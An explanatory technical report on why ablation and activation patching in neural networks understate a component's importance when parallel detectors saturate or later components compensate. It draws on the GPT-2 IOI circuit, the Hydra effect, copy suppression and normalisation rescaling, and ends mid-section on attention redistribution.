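# How redundant detectors and backup components mislead ablation studies of neural networks

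## How ablation and patching measure the importance of a component

In an ablation study, a researcher switches off or overwrites one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. Ablation is a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute.

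Ablating an important component may barely change the output, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. People usually conclude that a component mattered if the output collapses and that it did not if the output barely changes, so they can underestimate a component that has a backup. The other part may have been working the whole time, driven by the same input and contributing enough to produce the answer without the ablated component, or it may have done little until the ablation and then changed its output in response. The final output can look much the same in both cases, but they distort estimates of importance differently and call for different follow-up experiments.

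### A transformer as a running sum

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers use it to pass information to one another.

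Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it uses a query vector from that position and a key vector from each source position to compute a weight for every token so far. It "attends" to the tokens with high weights, copying information from them. An MLP layer is a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. The heads within a layer run independently, as Elhage and colleagues showed, and their outputs are summed. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless something later cancels it, so a later component reads a total. If two earlier heads wrote the same thing, it receives their sum.

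At the last position the model converts the final stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the logit of a token *y* is a plain sum, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out in this form:

$$\text{logit}(y) = r_y \cdot \Big( h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell} a^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell} m^{(\ell)} \Big)$$

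Here *r*<sub>y</sub> is a fixed vector belonging to the token *y*, *h*<sup>(0)</sup> is the vector entering the first layer, and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Multiplying out the bracket gives every component its own term. A researcher can then measure how much each component adds to the logit of the right answer without removing any of them, which is called direct logit attribution. Normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides the whole stream by a number that depends on the stream's size, and therefore on every component. Direct logit attribution has to treat that number as a constant.

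### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

Much of what researchers know about backup components comes from one task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), can be solved with a simple procedure: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

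Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a value at which the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to most others partly because components that only make names more likely in general don't affect it, since they raise both logits alike. They also prefer it because it is almost linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the logit of a wrong answer the model was confident in, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had repaired something.

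The product of the study was a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. This one has 26 attention heads. Their main roles, in the "Mary and John" sentence, are these:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the position of the repeated name into the stream.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route: earlier "previous-token" heads copy information about each token onto the token after it, and the induction heads use that copy to attend from the second "John" to the word following the first.
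- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) sit at the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John", and lower the attention that the name movers pay to "John".
- Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads attend to the same name but write against it, which lowers the logit of "Mary".
- Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, on Wang and colleagues' account, but take over that role after an ablation of the name movers.

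*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) still describes the circuit as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model, and as the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic model.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a head, a researcher has to replace its output with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Later layers may depend on a head's average output as a roughly constant offset, and deleting that offset disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, still offers it for cases with no matched pair of inputs, with the warning that it puts the model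 in states outside its normal range.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

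Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on some other input, so the replacement is a value the model really produces. A single replacement may happen to help or hurt, so researchers average over many. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each case.

### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses the other input so that the two prompts differ in one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) does this for the IOI task by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

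1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every component. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and save those outputs too. This is the corrupted run.
3. For noising, run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component with its corrupted value. For denoising, run the corrupted prompt again and overwrite the component with its clean value.
4. Let all later components recompute, and record the logit difference.
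5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary, by checking whether the behaviour breaks without it. Denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results for the same component, partly because of redundancy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say that noising is the current default for measuring importance.

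To compare components, researchers usually put the result on a scale. For denoising it is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *LD* is the logit difference, always taken between the same two names. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5, and restoring one head brings the corrupted run up to −2.1. The head's effect is 1.4 out of 7, or 0.2. An effect of 1 would mean that the head alone restored the whole behaviour.

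A component can score zero in a patching experiment because its output did not differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. This finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that register "the answer is a country", even if the model needs them. The same happens in the IOI circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and noising leaves all four of the heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues class as induction heads outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, noising ranks one of those four second in the whole model. It is therefore worth checking whether the prompts varied the right thing before attributing a small effect to redundancy.

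### Total effect and direct effect

Ablation and direct logit attribution both put a number on a component's importance, and they measure different quantities. McGrath and colleagues state the difference in the language of causal inference. Let *Y* be the output measure and let an intervention change a component's value from *z* to *z′*. The total effect is the change in *Y* when everything downstream recomputes:

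$$TE = Y(z') - Y(z)$$

For the direct effect, the researcher makes the same change but holds all the other components at their clean values:

$$DE = Y(z',\ \text{others clean}) - Y(z)$$

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. Direct logit attribution gives its direct effect, up to a sign, if the normalisation constant is held fixed. This equivalence is exact for zero ablation. In resample ablation, the replacement value also makes a contribution, but it is usually negligible.

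A component's direct and total effects can differ even when no backup component is involved. A duplicate-token head acts at the second "John", several words before the end of the prompt, and its output can reach the final position only through later attention heads. Its direct effect on the answer is therefore zero by construction, even if the model could not do the task without it. This led McGrath and colleagues to expect total effects at least as large as direct ones, since removing a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later components. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers.

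Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing this contribution by ablation should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, downstream changes have made up the other 0.3. Someone who ran only the ablation would estimate the head's importance at 0.2 and would not know about the other 0.3.

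### When a small effect means little importance

This report examines the inference that a component matters little if ablating or patching it has a small effect. Zhang and Nanda describe the standard reading, in which the patching effect indicates how important an activation is, and repeating the test on every component shows which ones matter. Methods that search for circuits use these effects as scores to decide which components to keep.

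In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation. In that theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An ablation tests for dependence, so it can miss a component that is one of several causes, each enough to produce the result on its own.

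Zhang and Nanda denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task, corrupting the prompts by swapping names and measuring the logit difference. They detected only one of the three name movers. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so the other two may have had real effects that fell below this threshold, and the result alone does not show redundancy. Still, a circuit built only from the detected heads would have left out two of the heads that write the answer.

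Two conditions together make the inference sound. The first is additivity: the component's contribution to the output must be the same whatever the other components are doing. If the output is *f*(*A*) + *g*(*B*), and *B* does not depend on *A*, then ablating *A* removes exactly what *A* contributed, and ablating both removes the sum of the two. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version. When the effect of changing a component simply adds to the effect of changing everything that bypasses it, noising and denoising return the same number. The other condition is that nothing downstream responds. Rushing and Nanda point out that if no later component depends on a head's output, the change in the logit equals the change in the head's direct effect. (Strictly, the normalisation constant must stay put as well.)

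Even when components' effects are additive, noising and denoising may not measure a head's full direct contribution. Suppose a later layer always subtracts half of whatever a head writes. This system is linear, so noising and denoising give the same result, but that result is only half of the head's direct contribution.

Some artificial models come close to satisfying the additivity condition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from hand-written programs, and in 99 of them the departure from additivity was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tested. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Training doesn't enforce this separation in an ordinary language model, where attention, MLP neurons and normalisation are all nonlinear and every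 later component can read what an earlier one wrote. In such a model, researchers can conclude from a small ablation effect that a component mattered little only if they have separate reason to think that contributions add and that nothing downstream responded.

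## Parallel detectors and reactive backups: two ways a loss stays hidden

The two conditions, additivity and no downstream response, can fail separately. When contributions do not add, parallel detectors, which respond independently to the same upstream input, can hide one another. If one of them is enough to bring the output to its full value, removing the other does not reduce the output. When a later component responds to the ablation, the loss can be hidden by reactive compensation, in which the change in that component's output restores some or all of the behaviour.

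### Two toy networks

Each network below has an input *X* that is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B*, and an output that should equal *X*.

$$\text{Parallel:}\quad A = X,\qquad B = X,\qquad \text{output} = \min(1,\;A+B)$$

$$\text{Reactive:}\quad A = X,\qquad B = X(1-A),\qquad \text{output} = A+B$$

When *X* is 1, both components in the parallel network write 1, and the reader (the last step, which combines what the components write) caps their sum of 2 at 1. In the reactive network, *A* writes 1, so the factor 1 − *A* is zero, *B* writes nothing, and the whole output comes from *A*. *B* is a dormant backup, meaning that it contributes only once *A* is gone.

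The clean run has *X* = 1 and the corrupted run has *X* = 0. Ablating a component here means setting it to 0. That is also its value in the corrupted run, so zero ablation and noising are the same experiment.

| Experiment | Parallel | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run: output | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate *A*: output | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate *B*: output | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate *A* and *B*: output | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate *A*, freeze *B* at its clean value: output | 1 | 0 |
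| Set *X* to 0 (the corrupted run): output | 0 | 0 |
| Patch clean *A* into the corrupted run: output | 1 | 1 |
| Patch clean *B* into the corrupted run: output | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate *A*: change in *B* itself | 0 | +1 |

Ablating *A* leaves the output at 1 in both networks. In the parallel network, *B* keeps writing 1, while in the reactive one *B* rises from 0 to 1. Ablating only *B* also leaves the output at 1, because *A* alone supplies the full output. Ablating both components brings the output to 0 in either network, so the pair matters, but this result doesn't distinguish the networks. Setting *X* to 0 also gives the same result in both, which shows that the behaviour depends on *X* but not what *A* and *B* each contribute.

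Freezing *B* at its clean value while ablating *A* distinguishes the two networks. In the parallel network, *B*'s clean value is 1, which it would write anyway, so freezing changes nothing and the ablation still doesn't reveal *A*'s contribution. In the reactive network, *B*'s clean value is 0, so ablating *A* with *B* frozen takes the output to 0. Denoising also distinguishes the networks. Copying *B*'s clean value into the corrupted run restores the output only in the parallel network, because in the reactive one *B* is 0 in both runs and the patch changes nothing. The most direct evidence, shown in the last row, comes from reading *B* before and after ablating *A*, which requires no output measure. *B* changes only in the reactive network.

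Heimersheim and Nanda model parallel components as an OR gate, in which denoising finds both components and noising finds neither. They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too, but this doesn't fit reactive backups. A reactive backup's clean value carries no signal, so denoising misses it, and a researcher who expected an OR gate would wrongly rule it out because of the null result.

Mueller recommends a broader search, in which the researcher also injects high activations into inactive components. Writing a 1 into *B* when *X* is 0 brings the reactive network's output to 1. But the same injection would work on any component that feeds the sum, including one that always writes 0. It therefore shows that a signal from *B* would affect the output, but not whether *B* would ever produce one.

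While *A* is intact, the usual tests cannot distinguish *B* from a useless component, because *B*'s direct contribution, ablation effect and patching effect are all zero on every input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in transformers, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model. The difference appears only after whatever keeps the backup inactive is removed.

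### Why a shared cause is not enough

The parallel network hides the loss of one detector because the reader caps its output, not because *X* drives both detectors. Suppose the reader adds the detectors without a cap, so that the output is *A* + *B*. The clean output is now 2. Ablating either detector lowers it to 1 and ablating both lowers it to 0, so each ablation shows that detector's full share, even though the detectors still have the same cause and agree on every input.

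The hiding comes from saturation, the reader's failure to respond in proportion once one detector has supplied enough signal. Saturation comes in degrees. If the cap is some number *c* between 1 and 2, then

$$\text{loss from ablating one} = c-1, \qquad \text{loss from ablating both} = c.$$

At *c* = 1.5, ablating either detector alone causes a loss of 0.5, and ablating both causes a loss of 1.5. The two separate losses add up to 1, and the remaining 0.5 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither single ablation reveals. The interaction is zero at *c* = 2 and the entire joint effect at *c* = 1.

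The reader that saturates can also be an output measure, in which case the researcher has introduced the redundancy by choosing that measure. Suppose two detectors each add 4 to the logit difference between a right name and a wrong one, and nothing else favours either name. Counting only these two names, the intact model gives the right one a probability of 99.97%. This falls to 98.2% without one detector and to 50% without both. Removing either detector alone therefore lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, while removing both lowers it by about fifty. The logit difference falls by 4 when either detector is removed and by 8 when both are, so it shows each detector's full contribution.

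A shared cause makes the masking reliable, because the detectors are active together on every input and no choice of inputs can show one working without the other. Detectors with different causes can also mask one another, but only on inputs where those causes occur together. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise a third neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the first two may have nearly the same effect, and ablating either may do little. Ablating the political neuron would have a clear effect on a prompt with political vocabulary and no place names. This is one reason Mueller wants more varied data in ablation studies.

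### What a backup can respond to

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as components that "jump into action" when others are disrupted. Within one forward pass, a later component can respond only to its own input, which is the residual stream as the ablation has left it. It cannot detect that the model's answer is missing, as the phrase might suggest, because computation runs from the first layer to the last and the output doesn't exist until every component has finished.

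The reactive network has the same limitation. *B* computes 1 − *A* from *A* alone and has no access to the output. Suppose a researcher removes *A* from *B*'s input but leaves *A*'s own contribution to the output in place. The output is still correct at that point, but *B* switches on anyway and raises it to 2. *B* follows a fixed rule, "write when *A* has not written", which happens to repair the output when *A* is missing from both *B*'s input and the output.

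Several practical consequences follow for transformers. Attention heads in the same layer run independently, so the ablation of one cannot change what another in that layer writes. If two heads in one layer turn out to be redundant with each other, they are parallel. A reactive backup has to sit further along, in a position that the ablated component's output can reach. (Over several passes the situation is different, because the model reads its own generated tokens as input and a later pass can respond to a bad one. Most ablation experiments measure a single next-token prediction.)

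The backup responds to the altered stream, so its response also depends on the value the researcher substitutes for *A*. If that value is *A*'s average over the two inputs, 0.5, *B* rises only to 0.5. The output is still 1, but half comes from the replacement value and half from *B*'s compensation. Different ablation methods can therefore give different estimates of how strongly a backup reacts, even in the same network.

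### Components that contribute and then contribute more

The toy networks are extremes. A real component may write part of the answer in the intact model and then write more of it after an ablation, while the reader saturates on top. Consider a third network:

$$A = X,\qquad B = X\big(0.3 + 0.5(1-A)\big),\qquad \text{output} = \min(1,\;A+B)$$

In the clean run, *A* writes 1 and *B* writes 0.3, and the cap holds the output at 1. Ablating *A* raises *B* to 0.8, so the output falls by only 0.2. With *B* frozen at 0.3, ablating *A* lowers the output by 0.7. The extra 0.5 is the loss that *B*'s increase had compensated for. Neither experiment detects the remaining 0.3 of *A*'s contribution, because the cap had already removed that much from the clean output. Ablating *B* alone leaves the output at 1, so *B* looks useless even though it is active in the clean run.

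In a case like this, we need to measure separately what *B* writes in the clean run and how much that output changes when *A* is ablated. *B* may already contribute in the clean run and then write more after the ablation, which would make it both a parallel detector and a reactive backup.

GPT-2 small's name movers and backup name movers seem to need this kind of description. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) noised each group of heads. The name movers scored 0.14 and the supposed backups 0.74, where a perfectly dormant group would have scored zero. On a second score, which averages over many choices of which later components to freeze at their clean values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Freezing cannot reveal a loss hidden by saturation alone, so the large rise for the name movers suggests that later components compensate for them. But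 the second score also averages over different sets of heads patched together, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers had named both structures long before anyone ablated an attention head. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* uses David Lewis's general definition, under which causation is redundant when several events occur and each would have caused the effect without the others. In symmetric overdetermination, all the candidate causes run to completion, as when two rocks hit a window at once. In preemption, one candidate causes the effect and stops the other from running to completion.

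In a standard example of preemption, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and does not shoot, but would have shot if she had not. The dictator's death does not depend on either assassin alone, although only the first killed him. The second assassin is a reactive backup who responds to the first assassin's action, not to whether the dictator survives.

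The most familiar example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her. Mueller uses Suzy and Billy to illustrate both structures. They throw simultaneously in the overdetermination version, and Suzy throws first in the preemption version, as in Hall's original. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption.

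Hall also draws these structures as diagrams of firing neurons. In the diagram of early preemption, a neuron both excites the route that leads to the effect and inhibits a neuron on the alternative route. The reactive network has the same structure. In a diagram of one form of late preemption, the effect itself sends an inhibitory signal back to the alternative route, so the backup process stops because the effect has already happened. A single forward pass has no connection that could carry such a signal, so the comparison does not extend to this case.

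The resemblance extends to the equations. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015) models the rocks with one variable for each throw and one for each hit. Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. If *X* stands for both throws, *A* for Suzy's hit and *B* for Billy's, then *B* = *X*(1 − *A*). Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. The fire equals the larger of two variables that are each 0 or 1, which is the same function as min(1, *A* + *B*).

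Halpern's test for a cause is also close to the freezing experiment. A candidate passes if the effect would not have occurred without it, when other variables may be held at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. In the forest fire, the match did fall, and if we hold that fixed, the forest burns with or without the lightning. Neither event alone is a cause under this definition, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. Likewise, in the table, freezing exposes *A* in the reactive network, but only a joint ablation exposes it in the parallel one.

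Theorists disagree about whether each overdetermining event is a cause. Schaffer argues that it is. Under Halpern's earlier definitions, each is also a cause, because the test can set the other event to a value it did not have. This amounts to ablating *A* in a network that has already lost *B*. Lewis thought that nobody has a clear judgment about such cases and that they should not decide between theories. An interpretability researcher can leave the question open, because it concerns what to call the detectors and does not affect the numbers in the table.

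The choice of variables matters more. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Judea Pearl, points out that a model containing only the two throws and the shattering cannot distinguish simultaneous hits from Suzy's hitting first. Of several refinements, Halpern and Pearl prefer adding a variable for each hit. Similarly, a researcher who records only which components were missing and whether the answer survived will get identical data from the two toy networks. Recording what *B* wrote would tell the networks apart.

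This creates a difficulty for the reply to the problem of overdetermination in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025). Yetman grants that an intervention without effect does not prove a component idle. If a grease fire and a lightning strike set a house alight together, preventing only one would not have saved it. With a time machine, though, one could prevent each in turn, and if the house burned both times, one would know that its burning was overdetermined. Researchers can in effect do this, because they can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like. But the reruns Yetman describes would give the same result for the reactive network, and also for two components that do nothing while a third produces the answer. Removing both components at once would rule out the idle pair. Distinguishing overdetermination from preemption would also require examining *B*.

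### How often redundancy hides a component completely

Mueller concludes that methods based on ablating one component at a time probably have much lower recall (the share of real causes a method finds) than people expect. The evidence that networks contain a great deal of redundancy is indirect. Engineers can prune trained models, or distil them into smaller ones, without losing much performance. These results fit saturating detectors and reactive backups equally well, and also fit plain surplus capacity.

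According to Mueller, preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. A single ablation reveals the active component, and ablating that component also exposes the backup. Overdetermination offers no obvious starting point, so it may require a search over sets of components. However, a single ablation reveals the active component only if the backup restores less than the full loss. In the reactive toy network, the backup restores all of it, so ablating *A* reveals nothing. Mueller's account does fit the compensation measured in language models, which Heimersheim and Nanda put at about 0.7 of the lost contribution. They argue that the remaining 0.3 is usually still large enough to see.

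Mueller also qualifies the argument from overdetermination. As of July 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model of components that were simultaneously active and each sufficient for the same effect. When several components push towards one result, their contributions often simply add, as with the uncapped reader. Ablating any one of them then makes a measurable difference, so single ablations will find them all. Showing that one of two heads hides the other therefore requires measuring how the reader responds to them, not just evidence that they carry the same information or that one signal drives both.

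Mueller argues that the components missed by single ablations may not be random, which makes the misses harder to accept in exchange for a tractable search. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds, and the resulting picture of the model will be skewed as well as incomplete.

A more serious objection is that the puzzles about rocks and assassins treat effects as all or nothing, whereas a network's outputs are continuous. Lewis moved away from all-or-nothing effects in 2000, when he redefined causation as influence on whether, when and how an event occurs. By that standard, a component counts as a cause if removing it changes the output at all. Mueller replies that the problem remains in a different form. Near the plateau of a saturating function, removing just one of two strong detectors changes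 the output only slightly. Methods for finding circuits usually turn such continuous effects into a binary choice by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some threshold. In the earlier example with probabilities, a threshold of five percentage points would discard both detectors, although together they account for the whole preference for the right name.

The objection works against partial redundancy, where a sensitive measure with a low threshold will pick up what remains of the effect, but not against complete redundancy. Hall describes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's variation on the rock-throwing story, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, an engine and instructions to make the bottle shatter exactly when and how it does. Suzy's throw is on target, so the Smart Rock never intervenes, but without her throw the bottle would have shattered at the same time and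 in the same way. Similarly, the reactive toy network outputs exactly 1 with or without *A*, so a finer measure of the output would show no difference.

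## How later components make up for an ablation

A later component's response to an ablation can reach the output by only three routes. If an ablation lowers a logit by less than the ablated head's direct effect, then later attention heads have written something different, later MLP layers have written something different, or the normalisation has changed. Rushing and Nanda use this to measure self-repair, the literature's general name for later components offsetting an ablation:

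$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta DE \;+ \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE \;+\; \Delta_{\text{norm}}$$

Here Δ*DE* is the change in a component's direct effect on the logit of the correct token, and the last term is the normalisation's contribution. The sum shows where the compensation occurs, but not why a component's output changed. Most of the explanations date from between July 2023 and February 2024, and they describe quite different processes.

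### A later attention layer takes over

In July 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Their model came from the Chinchilla family and had 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played professionally, and proceeded as follows:

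1. Run the prompt and record how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top token.
2. Run it again, replacing the output of one whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record every layer's direct contribution again.
4. Compare the two records layer by layer, averaging over the replacement prompts.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers also compensated. They had been lowering that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

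McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer on every prompt and compared each layer's direct effect with the total response of the layers after it. In the middle of the network, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers subtracting less, so the 92% figure is not evidence that one attention layer replaced another. Changes in attention mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier.

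Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward the same robustness, but they did not test this. Because they ablated whole layers, they also did not determine which heads were responding or what those heads were responding to.

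### Suppression weakens when there is less to suppress

One kind of compensation is well understood at the level of a single head. In October 2023, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small does. Wang and colleagues had already classed it as a negative name mover because it writes against the correct name in the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues found that it does much the same thing on ordinary text. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

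1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. The head's query at "and" reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against the word it attends to. The logit of "love" falls, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues fed the head's query a prediction of one token at a time, and for 95.72% of the vocabulary the query matched that same token most strongly. They also had the head attend to one token at a time, and for 84.70% of the vocabulary that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does except these two operations and ran the model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the output probabilities, relative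 to a baseline in which they mean-ablated the head's direct effect.

A head of this kind compensates automatically. In the "Mary and John" prompt, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the negative heads respond by partly lowering it. When the name movers are ablated, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three name movers. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Other heads, which copy names, also compensated by attending more to "Mary" once the name movers no longer copied it.

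The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If the layer 10 head doesn't suppress a predicted word, the prediction stays in the stream and the layer 11 head suppresses it instead. McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating the first head's influence on later components while leaving its direct contribution to the output in place. Both heads then lowered the probability of some of the same words, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose about twice as much as when they left the connection between the two heads intact.

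McGrath and colleagues used the term erasure for a later MLP layer partly cancelling what an earlier component wrote. In February 2024, Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7*x*. The head's direct effect is *x*, but ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda call the missing subtraction anti-erasure.

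The neuron makes up for the head's ablation only if it depends on the head. If some earlier signal drove both separately, the neuron would go on subtracting 0.7*x* after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full *x*. Finding a head and a neuron that always appear together with opposite signs therefore doesn't establish erasure. A researcher has to ablate the head and check that the neuron changes.

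Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, an open research model. They used text from the Pile, the model's training data, and looked at the tokens where the final MLP layer compensated most. The neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole raised that logit.

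A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. Llama-7B's MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, and its compensation was measured on the 2% of tokens where a chosen head's direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, the top compensating neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of that effect. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions and largely cancelled out, so adding up only the top compensators can give more than the layer's total compensation.

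### The final normalisation rescales what remains

Compensation can occur even when no later head or neuron changes at all. The normalisation before the logits, called LayerNorm in these models, divides the stream by a scale factor *S* proportional to its length as a vector. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. If the scale factor becomes *S′* after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that

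$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

when the normalisation is the only thing downstream. The first term can be surprisingly large because it multiplies the whole logit and not just the head's share of it. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and *S* is 2% larger than *S′*. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

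The same equation holds for a logit difference, with the difference in place of the logit. If the difference is 3.5, a 2% rescaling adds only 0.07. Researchers who measure a single token's logit will therefore usually see more of this effect than those who measure a logit difference.

To show that normalisation can compensate for an ablation in practice, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. The model's last attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after the head. Among the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, the residual stream's scale fell on 100% under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could even raise the correct token's logit when that head had been contributing positively to it.

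Averaged over heads in many layers and several models, the rescaling restored about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. They had first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but the finding led them to think that some or many cases might be side effects of pushing a model into states it never normally reaches.

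### Attention moves to other positions

A more recently described mechanism operates inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights come from a softmax over one score per position, so they add up to 1. If an ablation removes one score, the other weights grow. The head's output stays the same if the positions that gain weight carry the same information as the one that lost it.

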